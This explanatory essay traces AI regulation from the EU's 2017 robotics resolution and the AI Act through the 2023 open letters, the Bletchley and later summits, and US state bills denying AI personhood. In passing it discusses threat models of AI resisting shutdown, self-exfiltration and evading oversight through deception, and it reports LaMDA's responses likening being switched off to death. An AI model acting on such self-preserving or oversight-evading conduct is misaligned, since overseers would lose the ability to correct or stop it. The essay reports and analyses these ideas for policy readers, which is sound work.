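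The committee cut the forecast about losing control of machines but added a demand that humans keep it. Paragraph 3 of the adopted text, which has no counterpart in Delvaux's draft, calls it essential to guarantee that "humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". Another new recital, proposed by the Swedish Green Max Andersson, says that designers must make it possible for humans to control and verify automated decision-making. Members presumably found it easier to agree that humans should keep control than to agree on how likely they were to lose it.

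### Asimov's laws in a legal text

The recital on self-awareness refers to the laws that Isaac Asimov invented for his robot stories in the 1940s. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. Delvaux's footnote also quotes a later law, which puts humanity as a whole first.

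The draft treated Asimov's laws as duties for the people who design, make and operate robots, on the grounds that the laws cannot be converted into machine code. But it did so only "until such time, if ever" that robots became self-aware, which implied that a self-aware robot might have such duties itself.

The draft's reasoning here is weak, because whether a law can be written as code is a separate matter from whether the machine is self-aware. A lift that will not move with its doors open follows a safety rule without being aware, and a self-aware robot might still break all its rules. The claim about code is also dated, since developers now train language models on principles written in ordinary language, though this does not guarantee that a model will follow them.

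Synadinos wanted to delete this recital too. Therese Comodini Cachia of Malta and Michał Boni of Poland proposed dropping self-awareness and applying Asimov's laws to the processes by which people give robots autonomy and the ability to learn. The committee adopted a shorter version of their idea, so self-awareness disappeared from the European text seven years before it appeared in China's safety framework. The change was an improvement because an engineer can test whether a robot learns from experience, but nobody had a test for robot self-awareness that a court could use. The European Parliament's record of that day's speeches, *Pravila civilnega prava o robotiki* (2017), shows that the British Labour member Alex Mayer said science fiction had not yet become science fact.

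Sources differ on the final vote. Parliament's press release, as EU Reporter published it, gives 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions, and Insurance Journal and Agence Europe report the same figures. The entry in Parliament's legislative database, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. The press release is probably right, because it was issued at the time of the vote. The database figure may belong to one of the many other votes on the resolution that day.

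### Who pays when a robot injures someone

Parliament asked the Commission to explore several legal options. The one that drew most attention was to create, in the long run, a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". This legal personhood would be based on a robot's autonomy, which the resolution defines as the ability to make decisions and carry them out without outside control, and describes as "purely technological".

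Suppose a private clinic buys a robot that carries linen and learns the quickest routes from experience. Staff tend to jump out of its way, so over four months it learns to take one corner fast. It knocks down a visitor, who breaks a hip and whose lost earnings and medical bills come to €60,000.

The EU's 1985 directive on product liability lets the visitor claim from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The visitor must still prove that the robot had a defect and that the defect caused the damage, as well as the damage itself. The manufacturer can defend itself under the directive by arguing that the robot had no defect when it left the factory and learned the habit later. The visitor might answer that a robot able to learn such a habit was defective from the start. That is a good argument, but proving it would probably take an expert and access to the manufacturer's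 records.

If the claim against the manufacturer fails, the visitor can sue the clinic under national law. In many countries this means proving negligence, for instance that the clinic ignored several near misses. Without such warnings, the visitor may get nothing. French law is more favorable to the visitor because the keeper of a thing is generally liable for the harm it causes, even without being at fault. The gap that worried Delvaux therefore existed, but its size depended on where the accident happened.

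If the robot were an electronic person, the visitor would claim against the robot. Its registration number would identify a fund or an insurance policy that the manufacturer, the clinic and others had paid into. The visitor would presumably have to prove only that the robot caused the injury, and the fund or insurer would pay the €60,000.

The case is harder when the fund is too small, for example if it holds only €40,000. The draft put no cap on claims for personal injury, so someone other than the fund would have to pay the remaining €20,000. For property damage, however, one option in the draft limited claims to the money in the fund. If the robot had wrecked a supplier's scanner worth €60,000, the supplier would lose €20,000, and the manufacturer and the clinic would owe nothing more, which would give them less reason to prevent another accident.

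People would supply the money in either system, because a robot has no wages. Under the draft, though, a robot's fund might have received donations and payments for the robot's services, and might even have made investments. Parliament cut that passage clumsily, so the adopted text says the fund would "not only serve the purpose of guaranteeing compensation" without naming a second purpose.

Making the robot a legal person adds little to this scheme. With a register, compulsory insurance and a fund, the visitor would not have to find a responsible human, and the resolution lists each of these as a separate option. Motor insurance already lets an injured pedestrian claim from the insurer, even though the car is not a legal person.

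Parliament also reversed part of Delvaux's rule for dividing responsibility. In her draft, the more a robot could learn or act by itself, the less responsibility other parties should bear, although a longer "education" would increase its teacher's share. This would have moved much of the cost of the clinic accident away from the manufacturer and the clinic. In the adopted text, greater autonomy and longer training both increase the trainer's responsibility, and paragraph 56 adds that, at least for now, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

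### The dispute over electronic persons

A 2016 study by the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans, which the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had itself commissioned, opposed legal personality for robots. It urged lawmakers to resist calls for "a legal personality based on science fiction". The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes its argument that giving person status to something neither living nor conscious would be an error, because "humankind would likely be demoted to the rank of a machine".

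A better objection to legal personhood for robots than their lack of consciousness is that they would need people to decide for them and answer for them in court, as directors do for companies. Once the law has identified those people, it could make them liable instead. The objection from consciousness is weaker because it would also rule out legal personhood for companies.

Critics objected to the proposal in an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. Hansens reports in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that 162 experts had signed it. They argued that the proposal rested on a mistaken belief that liability for robots would be impossible to prove, overestimated what robots could do, and reflected a view distorted by science fiction. They also rejected three models for the new status. They argued that the natural person model would give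 robots human rights, and that the company and trust models would not work because companies and trusts depend on people to run them.

Delvaux replied that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had asked only for a study of a possible legal status. She said she personally preferred to assign responsibility for a risk to the person best placed to prevent it. She added that some of the signatories had helped with the work that led to the report.

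Her reply describes the adopted text fairly, since that text asks the Commission only to "explore, analyse and consider" the options. It fits the draft less well. The draft also asked only for a study, but it described electronic persons as having "specific rights and obligations", and one of its recitals said it was increasingly urgent to decide whether robots should have a legal status. Delvaux herself proposed removing the claim of urgency in October 2016, and the wording about specific rights was also gone by the final vote. Her draft also made strict liability (liability without proof of fault) the rule, whereas the adopted text let the Commission choose between that and the approach she said she preferred.

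The press made the misunderstanding worse. The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons’* reported that members had voted to propose granting robots legal status, presenting one item on a list of options as the main demand. In *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017), Robohub regretted that most headlines were about personhood, because it considered the proposed code of ethics for designers more important. But personhood for robots makes a better news story than an insurance scheme. Several US states have since considered or passed laws denying AI personhood, although no proposal to grant it was close to becoming law there.

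### What the public told Parliament

Parliament also ran an online consultation on robotics and AI. It opened in February 2017, about a week before the vote, and closed around the start of June, so its results could not have influenced the resolution. About 300 people and organisations replied, most of them individuals. Roughly nine in ten wanted public regulation, and nearly all of those preferred European or international rules to national ones.

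These numbers mostly describe people who had heard of the consultation and cared enough to fill it in. The Commission's Eurobarometer survey of March 2017, which covered almost 28,000 people across the EU, is a better guide to public opinion. About 61 percent had a positive view of robots and AI, and 88 percent agreed that these technologies need careful management. Careful management is easy to agree with, and it could mean anything from a safety label to a ban. Both results suggest that Parliament would have met little public resistance to some kind of regulation, but neither shows that Europeans wanted electronic persons or feared self-aware machines.

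### From the resolution to the AI Act

The Commission did not propose the robotics directive that Parliament had requested. According to the Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, one response to the request was that existing laws on machinery and general product safety already applied to robots. In April 2018 the Commission published an AI strategy, and a year later its expert group issued ethics guidelines that made human agency and oversight their first requirement. Another Commission expert group, on liability, concluded in 2019 that giving autonomous systems legal personality was unnecessary.

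Parliament had dropped the idea by October 2020, when it said in a new resolution on liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. It now focused on the danger of particular uses rather than the nature of robots. According to Parltrack, it also wanted an exhaustive list of high-risk AI systems, which the Commission would review at least every six months.

The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, classifies AI by risk. It bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses such as medical devices and recruitment software. Several of these requirements resemble requests in the 2017 resolution.

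| Idea in the robotics texts of 2016 and 2017 | What the AI Act did with it |
|---|---|
| Humans control intelligent machines at all times | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and interrupt them |
| Designers build in "kill switches" (the draft's model licence) | Oversight measures may include a stop button |
| A "black box" records what an advanced robot does | High-risk systems must keep automatic logs |
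| A register of advanced robots | A public EU database lists many high-risk systems |
| Compulsory insurance and a compensation fund | The Act contains neither |
| Electronic persons | The Act puts its duties on companies, public bodies and other people |

The resemblance does not prove that the resolution caused these rules, since many of them are common in product safety law and the ethics guidelines came between the resolution and the Act. The Act does not mention Asimov's laws or robot self-awareness, but the worry about control did return. A recital on the most capable general-purpose models mentions "unintended issues of control" and models that copy themselves, and the code of practice for developers of such models, published in 2025, lists loss of control as one of the risks they must assess. This is closer to Delvaux's draft than to the resolution Parliament adopted.

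The AI Act does not specify who must compensate the injured visitor. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 after it had made little progress. The EU did replace the 1985 directive on product liability with one that explicitly covers software. The new directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning and allows them to order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective. The new rules apply to products sold after 9 December 2026 and would make the visitor's claim against the manufacturer much easier without giving the robot legal personhood.

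The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most high-risk requirements, including human oversight, were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, after pressure from industry and delays in technical standards, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery, which would include many robots.

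## The open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit

In 2017 the European Parliament cut a forecast about losing control of AI from its robotics resolution. In November 2023, less than eight months after an open letter put the subject on front pages, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged in a joint declaration that controlling AI could become a problem. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 explains much of the change, because politicians could now type questions into the kind of system they were discussing instead of having to imagine it.

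Specialists had been refining the argument for years. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that a machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In Wiener's bottle factory example, the owner noticed the problem too late. Russell's argument implies that the machine would also obstruct an owner who tried to shut it down.

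In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided a longer version of the argument into six claims, from the feasibility of highly capable, planning AI by 2070 to a permanent catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated how likely each claim was if the earlier ones were true. Multiplying the estimates gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 percent. These are one person's guesses, and Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10 percent, but the method at least lets sceptics identify the step they think is wrong.

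### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* cites both works in its notes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published this open letter with the date 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The signatories included Elon Musk, Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers. The institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures.

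The signatories described a race to build digital minds that nobody, "not even their creators", could "understand, predict, or reliably control". This is close to loss of control in the strict sense. Their question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" is much vaguer. It comes after questions about propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might replace people, and just before a demand that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. A reader could take it as a fear of machines escaping or of companies gaining power over everyone else. The ambiguity probably helped the institute collect signatures, because people who worried only about the companies could sign too.

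During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write safety rules that would make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories cited human cloning, among other technologies that society has held back, as evidence that a pause was possible. But hardly any company stood to make money from cloning people, while several were already competing to sell AI.

Some of the researchers the institute had cited objected within days. In *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Reuters reported complaints from four of them and noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. The first work in the letter's notes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about harms from language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They answered that the harm came from what companies were doing at the time, and that talk of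 powerful digital minds hid this. Musk was also an awkward ally because he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter's date.

### Altman before the Senate

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows how hard it was to keep the conversation on loss of control. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said that perhaps his biggest nightmare was the "looming new industrial revolution" and the loss of jobs it would bring. He then quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind.

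After Altman answered the question about jobs, Marcus told the senators that Altman's worst fear was not about employment and that he had never said what it was. When pressed, Altman said only that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world".

Altman described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and said people had a great deal of control over it. His proposals were mostly for later systems. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific rules, Altman suggested an agency that would license the most capable models, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. One test would check whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and get out of its developer's computers.

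The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* took this as a hint at AI that could manipulate people into giving up control, and reported the objection that such fears were a "science fiction trope". Robert Morris's program had already copied itself in 1988, but the idea that a capable AI system might do so on its own initiative was speculative.

Machine self-awareness came up briefly. Marcus said that machines did not have it and that people might never want to build machines that did. When Blumenthal asked how soon it might arrive, Marcus replied that nobody really understood what self-awareness was, so it was hard to say. He estimated that self-improvement was 2 to 20 years away. No senator proposed a rule about self-awareness.

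Senator Josh Hawley asked whether the pause letter was right. Altman objected to a "calendar-clock pause" because it was unclear what should happen when the six months ran out. Marcus had signed the letter "spiritually, not literally" and now wanted to delay only the release of systems to very large numbers of people. Senator Cory Booker said that nobody was pausing, although Altman had just told the senators that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. The pause the letter called for would therefore apparently have changed OpenAI's plans little, and it would not have achieved much unless someone used the time to write rules.

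Senator Dick Durbin could not recall another time when large companies had come to the Senate and pleaded for regulation. IBM did not want a new agency, though, and Congress has not created one. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

### The extinction statement

Two weeks after the hearing, Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The other signatories included Bengio, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google to speak freely about AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

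The sentence does not contain the word "control". A person could sign it without believing that AI would escape human control, because AI could also contribute to extinction while obeying its user, for example by helping a terrorist design a virus. The sentence also includes no deadline or rule, so Altman could sign it after rejecting the pause without contradicting himself. The center's stated aim was to make it easier for experts to admit their concern in public, and it succeeded. The sentence was also short enough for politicians to quote, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament that September.

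In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, compared the situation to the period before the atomic bomb, when nuclear scientists discussed what was coming. Durbin had already noted a weakness in that comparison at the hearing: the American government was involved in nuclear research from the start, whereas private companies were building AI.

### Bletchley Park

British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May. On 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, he announced an international summit. The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and others had broken German codes during the Second World War.

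Two days before the summit, US President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report to the government when they trained the largest models. Its definition of such models listed evading human control or oversight through deception as a dangerous ability. The order put loss of control into a legal document, though it did not ban anything. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

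The summit's own text was weaker and had far more support. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government, 28 countries and the EU agreed that substantial risks may arise from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. The declaration doesn't mention extinction or make any claim about what machines might want. China and the United States both signed, which was the summit's main achievement and probably explains the cautious wording.

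The signatories promised to study the risks together and develop policies, while accepting that their approaches might differ. They said that developers of the most capable models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but did not say what would happen to a developer that neglected it. A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing models with the companies. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU as participants, along with firms including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, but does not list China.

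### From safety to action

No government imposed a moratorium and no leading laboratory announced a pause, but several governments set up AI safety institutes. Britain used the summit to launch what ministers, in a statement published by the UK Parliament, called the world's first. The United States announced its own the same week, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and others followed. The British and American institutes hired people who could test models for dangerous abilities, but depended on the companies for access and could not block a release.

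Governments probably used their strongest language on control at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that severe risks could come from systems that evade human oversight, including by copying themselves without permission. This was essentially Altman's test from the Senate hearing. China did not sign the ministers' statement. Sixteen companies also promised to set limits on the risks they would tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits.

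Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report. Its second edition, published in February 2026, classes loss of control as a kind of malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. The experts judged that AI systems could not yet cause such scenarios but were improving in relevant abilities. This judgment predates the warnings that company staff issued later in 2026. The report is much more useful to governments than the Bletchley Declaration because an institute can try to measure the abilities, tendencies and access on which the severe scenarios depend.

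By the Paris summit of February 2025, the politics had changed. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit, and its declaration was mostly about access to AI, jobs, competition and energy use. About 60 countries signed, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He promised a new industrial revolution on the scale of the steam engine if regulators did not prevent it. Less than two years earlier, Blumenthal had used the same comparison to warn about job losses.

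Within months, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both continued to test models. The 2026 summit, in New Delhi, was called the AI Impact Summit.

### A prohibition instead of a pause

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the pause letter, responded with a stronger demand in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The preamble lists loss of control among the concerns, along with economic disempowerment, loss of freedom and extinction.

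The new demand depends on conditions rather than a date, which solves the problem Altman had raised with the 2023 letter when he asked what would happen after six months. But the statement does not specify who decides when scientists agree, or how large a public majority is enough. It also covers only superintelligence, so a company could keep building better models as long as it denied being close to superintelligence.

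Even the signatories disagree about whether they signed a call for a ban. One described the text in Asia Times as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell insisting that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell's reading is generous, since the text contains the word "prohibition", but he is right that the conditions resemble those for a new drug, which a company may not sell until it has shown that the drug is safe.

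The signatories were politically much more diverse than in 2023. Hinton, Bengio and five Nobel laureates signed, as did Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and several evangelical leaders. The institute later counted more than 134,000 signatures. Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. They had all signed the extinction statement in 2023, which required nothing of them, but the prohibition would have applied to their own plans.

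### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics also objected to the letters' focus on future catastrophe. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee later called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The committee did not rule out catastrophe. The article also asks whose safety is at stake when wealthy countries rank extinction first, given that people in Kenya and elsewhere already suffer from disinformation.

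*Big bang, low bar* defends the warnings against criticism in *Nature* with a principle from risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the more unlikely it must be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to study extinction, but it does not settle how much attention to take from other issues, which was the critics' main concern.

Many critics also suspect the warnings help the companies. The Los Angeles Times questioned in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and a firm that discusses distant dangers may face fewer questions about copyright or bias. Licensing could also protect large firms from small rivals that cannot afford to comply, as Marcus told the senators. Altman said small companies and open-source projects should face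 lighter rules, but he would have benefited from a licence that only a few firms could get.

This suspicion explains some company behaviour better than it explains the warnings as a whole. Hinton and Russell had no AI product to sell, and the companies' later absence from the superintelligence statement suggests that they endorse warnings only while doing so demands little of them. A warning that benefits a company commercially can also still be true.

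The claim about attention is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential risk, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

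The table shows the effect of the existential headlines in points on the rating scale. If these headlines distracted people, the ratings for immediate harm would fall. The figure in brackets is the p-value, corrected for the many hypotheses tested. It is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
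|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
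| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm, and in six of the seven results for immediate harm the rating rose slightly or hardly changed. The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the third study, where the uncorrected figures imply that any drop was probably smaller than 0.2 points. The third study is an imperfect check, however, because half the participants in the second study were British and none in the third were. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

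Hoes and Gilardi therefore have fairly good evidence that a frightening headline does not make readers forget about bias or job losses. But the participants saw a handful of headlines once, rather than months of coverage. They could also rate every danger highly, whereas legislatures and newspapers have to choose which dangers get a hearing or a place on the front page. A review of research on how people humanise chatbots, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

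The evidence about institutions is more mixed. Most of the questions at the Senate hearing were about elections, copyright, privacy and jobs, and near the end Marcus said that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Bletchley fits the critics' account better. Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained to Sunak that it marginalised the workers and communities AI already affected. In the EU, concern about extreme risks did not displace older concerns. Lawmakers finishing the AI Act in the same months added duties for models that pose such risks and kept the rules on recruitment software and medical devices.

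## American state laws that deny AI sentience and personhood

Since 2022, legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills to stop AI from becoming a legal person, and a few also declare that AI cannot be conscious. Four states have passed laws on personhood. The sponsors are partly responding to people who believe a machine has feelings or who want to marry one, although the first law came before the most famous of these claims.

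### LaMDA, weddings and Claude

In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed that the company's experimental chatbot system LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine had been testing it for hate speech and noticed that its responses mentioned its rights. The transcript he published includes responses from LaMDA stating that it was a person and that being switched off would be "exactly like death". Lemoine also invited a lawyer to talk to it.

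Google replied that its ethicists and engineers had reviewed the claim and found no evidence for it and a lot against it. The company put Lemoine on leave for breaking confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July. Google published little of its evidence, but Lemoine's transcript is weak evidence too. LaMDA had learned from huge amounts of human writing, in which people fear death and fictional robots fear being switched off, so it could have produced those sentences without feeling anything. Lemoine also asked leading questions, including one that assumed LaMDA wanted more people to know it was sentient. In 1950 Turing had doubted that anyone who heard a machine defend its own sonnet would still call this an easy contrivance, but most experts who read the LaMDA transcript described it in roughly those terms.

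Lemoine said his belief was religious rather than scientific. Some legislators who want to rule out machine consciousness also give religious reasons.

A few people have held weddings with software. Akihiko Kondo married a hologram of the virtual singer Hatsune Miku in Tokyo in 2018, and in 2023 Rosanna Ramos of New York said she had married a Replika chatbot she had made. Neither marriage had any legal effect. *Ohio’s AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* (Alexander and Simon, 2025) cites a survey of about 1,000 American high school students in which 19 percent said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. The share who had been in one themselves is probably much lower, because many students could have been reporting the same person's relationship.

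Legislators will find it harder to dismiss a company that is unsure about its own product. Anthropic has called the moral status of its Claude models "deeply uncertain", meaning that it does not know whether their interests matter for their own sake. In 2025 it let some models end abusive conversations, in case such conversations could harm the models. In April 2026 its researchers reported emotion-like patterns inside a model that affect its behaviour. As Tony Rost notes in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, the researchers cautioned that this does not show whether the model feels anything. OpenAI has been more reserved. Joanne Jang, then its head of model behaviour, wrote in June 2025 that the company wanted ChatGPT to be warm without implying that it had an inner life.

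Some critics suspect that companies say they are uncertain about AI consciousness to deflect oversight. That is possible, but it would risk hurting sales, because customers might hesitate to use a product that could suffer.

### From rivers to chatbots

The table shows where the main measures stood in December 2026.

| State | Measure | What it does, or would have done, about AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
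| Idaho | House Bill 720 (2022) | Forbids granting it personhood | Law |
| North Dakota | House Bill 1361 (2023) | Leaves it out of the general definition of "person" | Law |
| Utah | House Bill 249 (2024) | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise its personhood | Law, challenged in court |
| Tennessee | House Bill 849 and Senate Bill 837 (2026) | Leaves it out of the general definition of "person" | Law |
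| Oklahoma | House Bill 3546 (2026) | Forbids granting it personhood | Died in the state Senate |
| Ohio | House Bill 469 (2025) | Forbids personhood and declares all AI nonsentient | In a House committee |
| Missouri and Wisconsin | Several bills | Forbid personhood and declare AI nonsentient | Lapsed |
| Washington and South Carolina | Several bills | Forbid personhood, using Utah's list of nonhuman things | Lapsed |

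Tammy Nichols, a Republican state representative, introduced Idaho's measure in February 2022. The legislature passed it that spring, and it took effect on 1 July, about three weeks after the LaMDA story. Nichols was less concerned about AI than about access to natural resources. According to Deseret News, she said campaigners across the country were trying to limit that access by seeking personhood for nonhuman things. Liebman (2026) adds in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that Nichols warned colleagues about an orangutan with legal rights, a tree that owned itself and a brothel staffed by robots.

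Two of these examples have some basis in fact. An Argentine judge called an orangutan named Sandra a nonhuman person in 2015. The city of Athens, Georgia, has a tree whose owner supposedly deeded it to itself in the 19th century. The robot brothel has little to do with personhood, since a state could ban one by regulating the business.

*Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) reports that Nichols also said, "We don’t want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences." This fear is more about rank than control, and it resembles the fear of humiliation that Burck described in 1964. A law that keeps machines from having more rights than children can't stop them from being better at mathematics.

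Cole Christensen, the sponsor of North Dakota's bill, originally wanted to deny personhood to corporations and government bodies as well as AI and animals. This would have caused serious disruption, since a corporation that was not a legal person could not sign a lease in its own name. Legislators replaced the ban with a general definition of "person", which, as Liebman points out, does not forbid anyone to grant personhood. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) traces the law to fears that digital systems would replace human government, a concern about loss of control that the definition does little to address.

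Utah's law denies personhood to land, plants, weather and atmospheric gases as well as AI. Its sponsor, Walt Brooks, told legislators that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates on behalf of animals, has challenged the law for interfering with the powers of judges. Rost found the same list of 11 categories in bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri. The Washington sponsor was reacting to voters in Everett, who had given the Snohomish River legal rights three months earlier. In many of these states, legislators voted on AI mainly because it was included in a bill that also covered rivers.

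Since 2025, sponsors have written more bills specifically about AI. In Tennessee, Representative Michele Reneau and Senator Mark Pody supported their bill by citing AI chief executives, suicides after conversations with chatbots, and chatbots on election ballots. The ballot example is misleading because the candidate was a man, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and promised to let a chatbot make the decisions. In the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), Pody said the bill would separate machines from "God-created life".

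Under the Tennessee bill as filed, machines were not "persons", "natural persons" or "life". The bill-tracking site FastDemocracy mentions only "person" in its summary of the enacted law. The House passed the bill 93 to 2 and the Senate 26 to 6, and it became law in April 2026.

Oklahoma came close to passing a law that denies AI personhood. Cody Maynard's bill passed the House by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 and cleared committee in the Senate, but never got a floor vote there. BillTrack50's *HB3546* lists it as dead on 14 May. Rost calls it an "AI consciousness bill", but the official summary mentions only personhood, which the bill would also deny to animals and inanimate objects, as such bills usually do. Maynard told HPPR, in *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), that many bills had got stuck in the Senate that year and that he would look at reviving some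 of his ideas. He did not blame President Trump's order discouraging state AI laws, because he thought none of his bills conflicted with it.

### Ohio House Bill 469

Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican, introduced the most ambitious of these bills, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, in September 2025. The comedian Stephen Colbert devoted a monologue to it, mostly because of the ban on marrying chatbots. One of the bill's 12 short sections deals with marriage.

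Claggett defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and producing outputs by some computational method. These functions include learning and problem solving, so the definition covers a 1990s chess program and probably a satnav. Alexander and Simon worry that it also covers brain implants and bionic limbs, and ask whether a patient with one could still marry. A court would almost certainly say yes, because the patient would still be a natural person even if the implant counted as AI.

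The broad definition does no harm in the ban on AI marriage, even if it covers a satnav, but it matters more in the safety sections, where it determines who must supervise a system and report accidents. The drafting is careless elsewhere too. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for the legislature's research office, notes that Claggett's bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term.

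Section 2 declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". It denies them any form of legal personhood and prohibits anyone from considering them to have "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". Claggett defines none of these words. A warehouse robot that tracks its own position is self-aware in the narrow sense, and an engineer could demonstrate this to a judge.

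The bill would bar an AI system from being the spouse or domestic partner of a human or another AI system. Claggett told WVXU, in *AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn* (2026), that the bill was more about keeping AI out of financial and legal decisions. For example, a spouse often makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot speak. But no American state allows marriage to software, and people can let a chatbot make decisions for them without marrying it.

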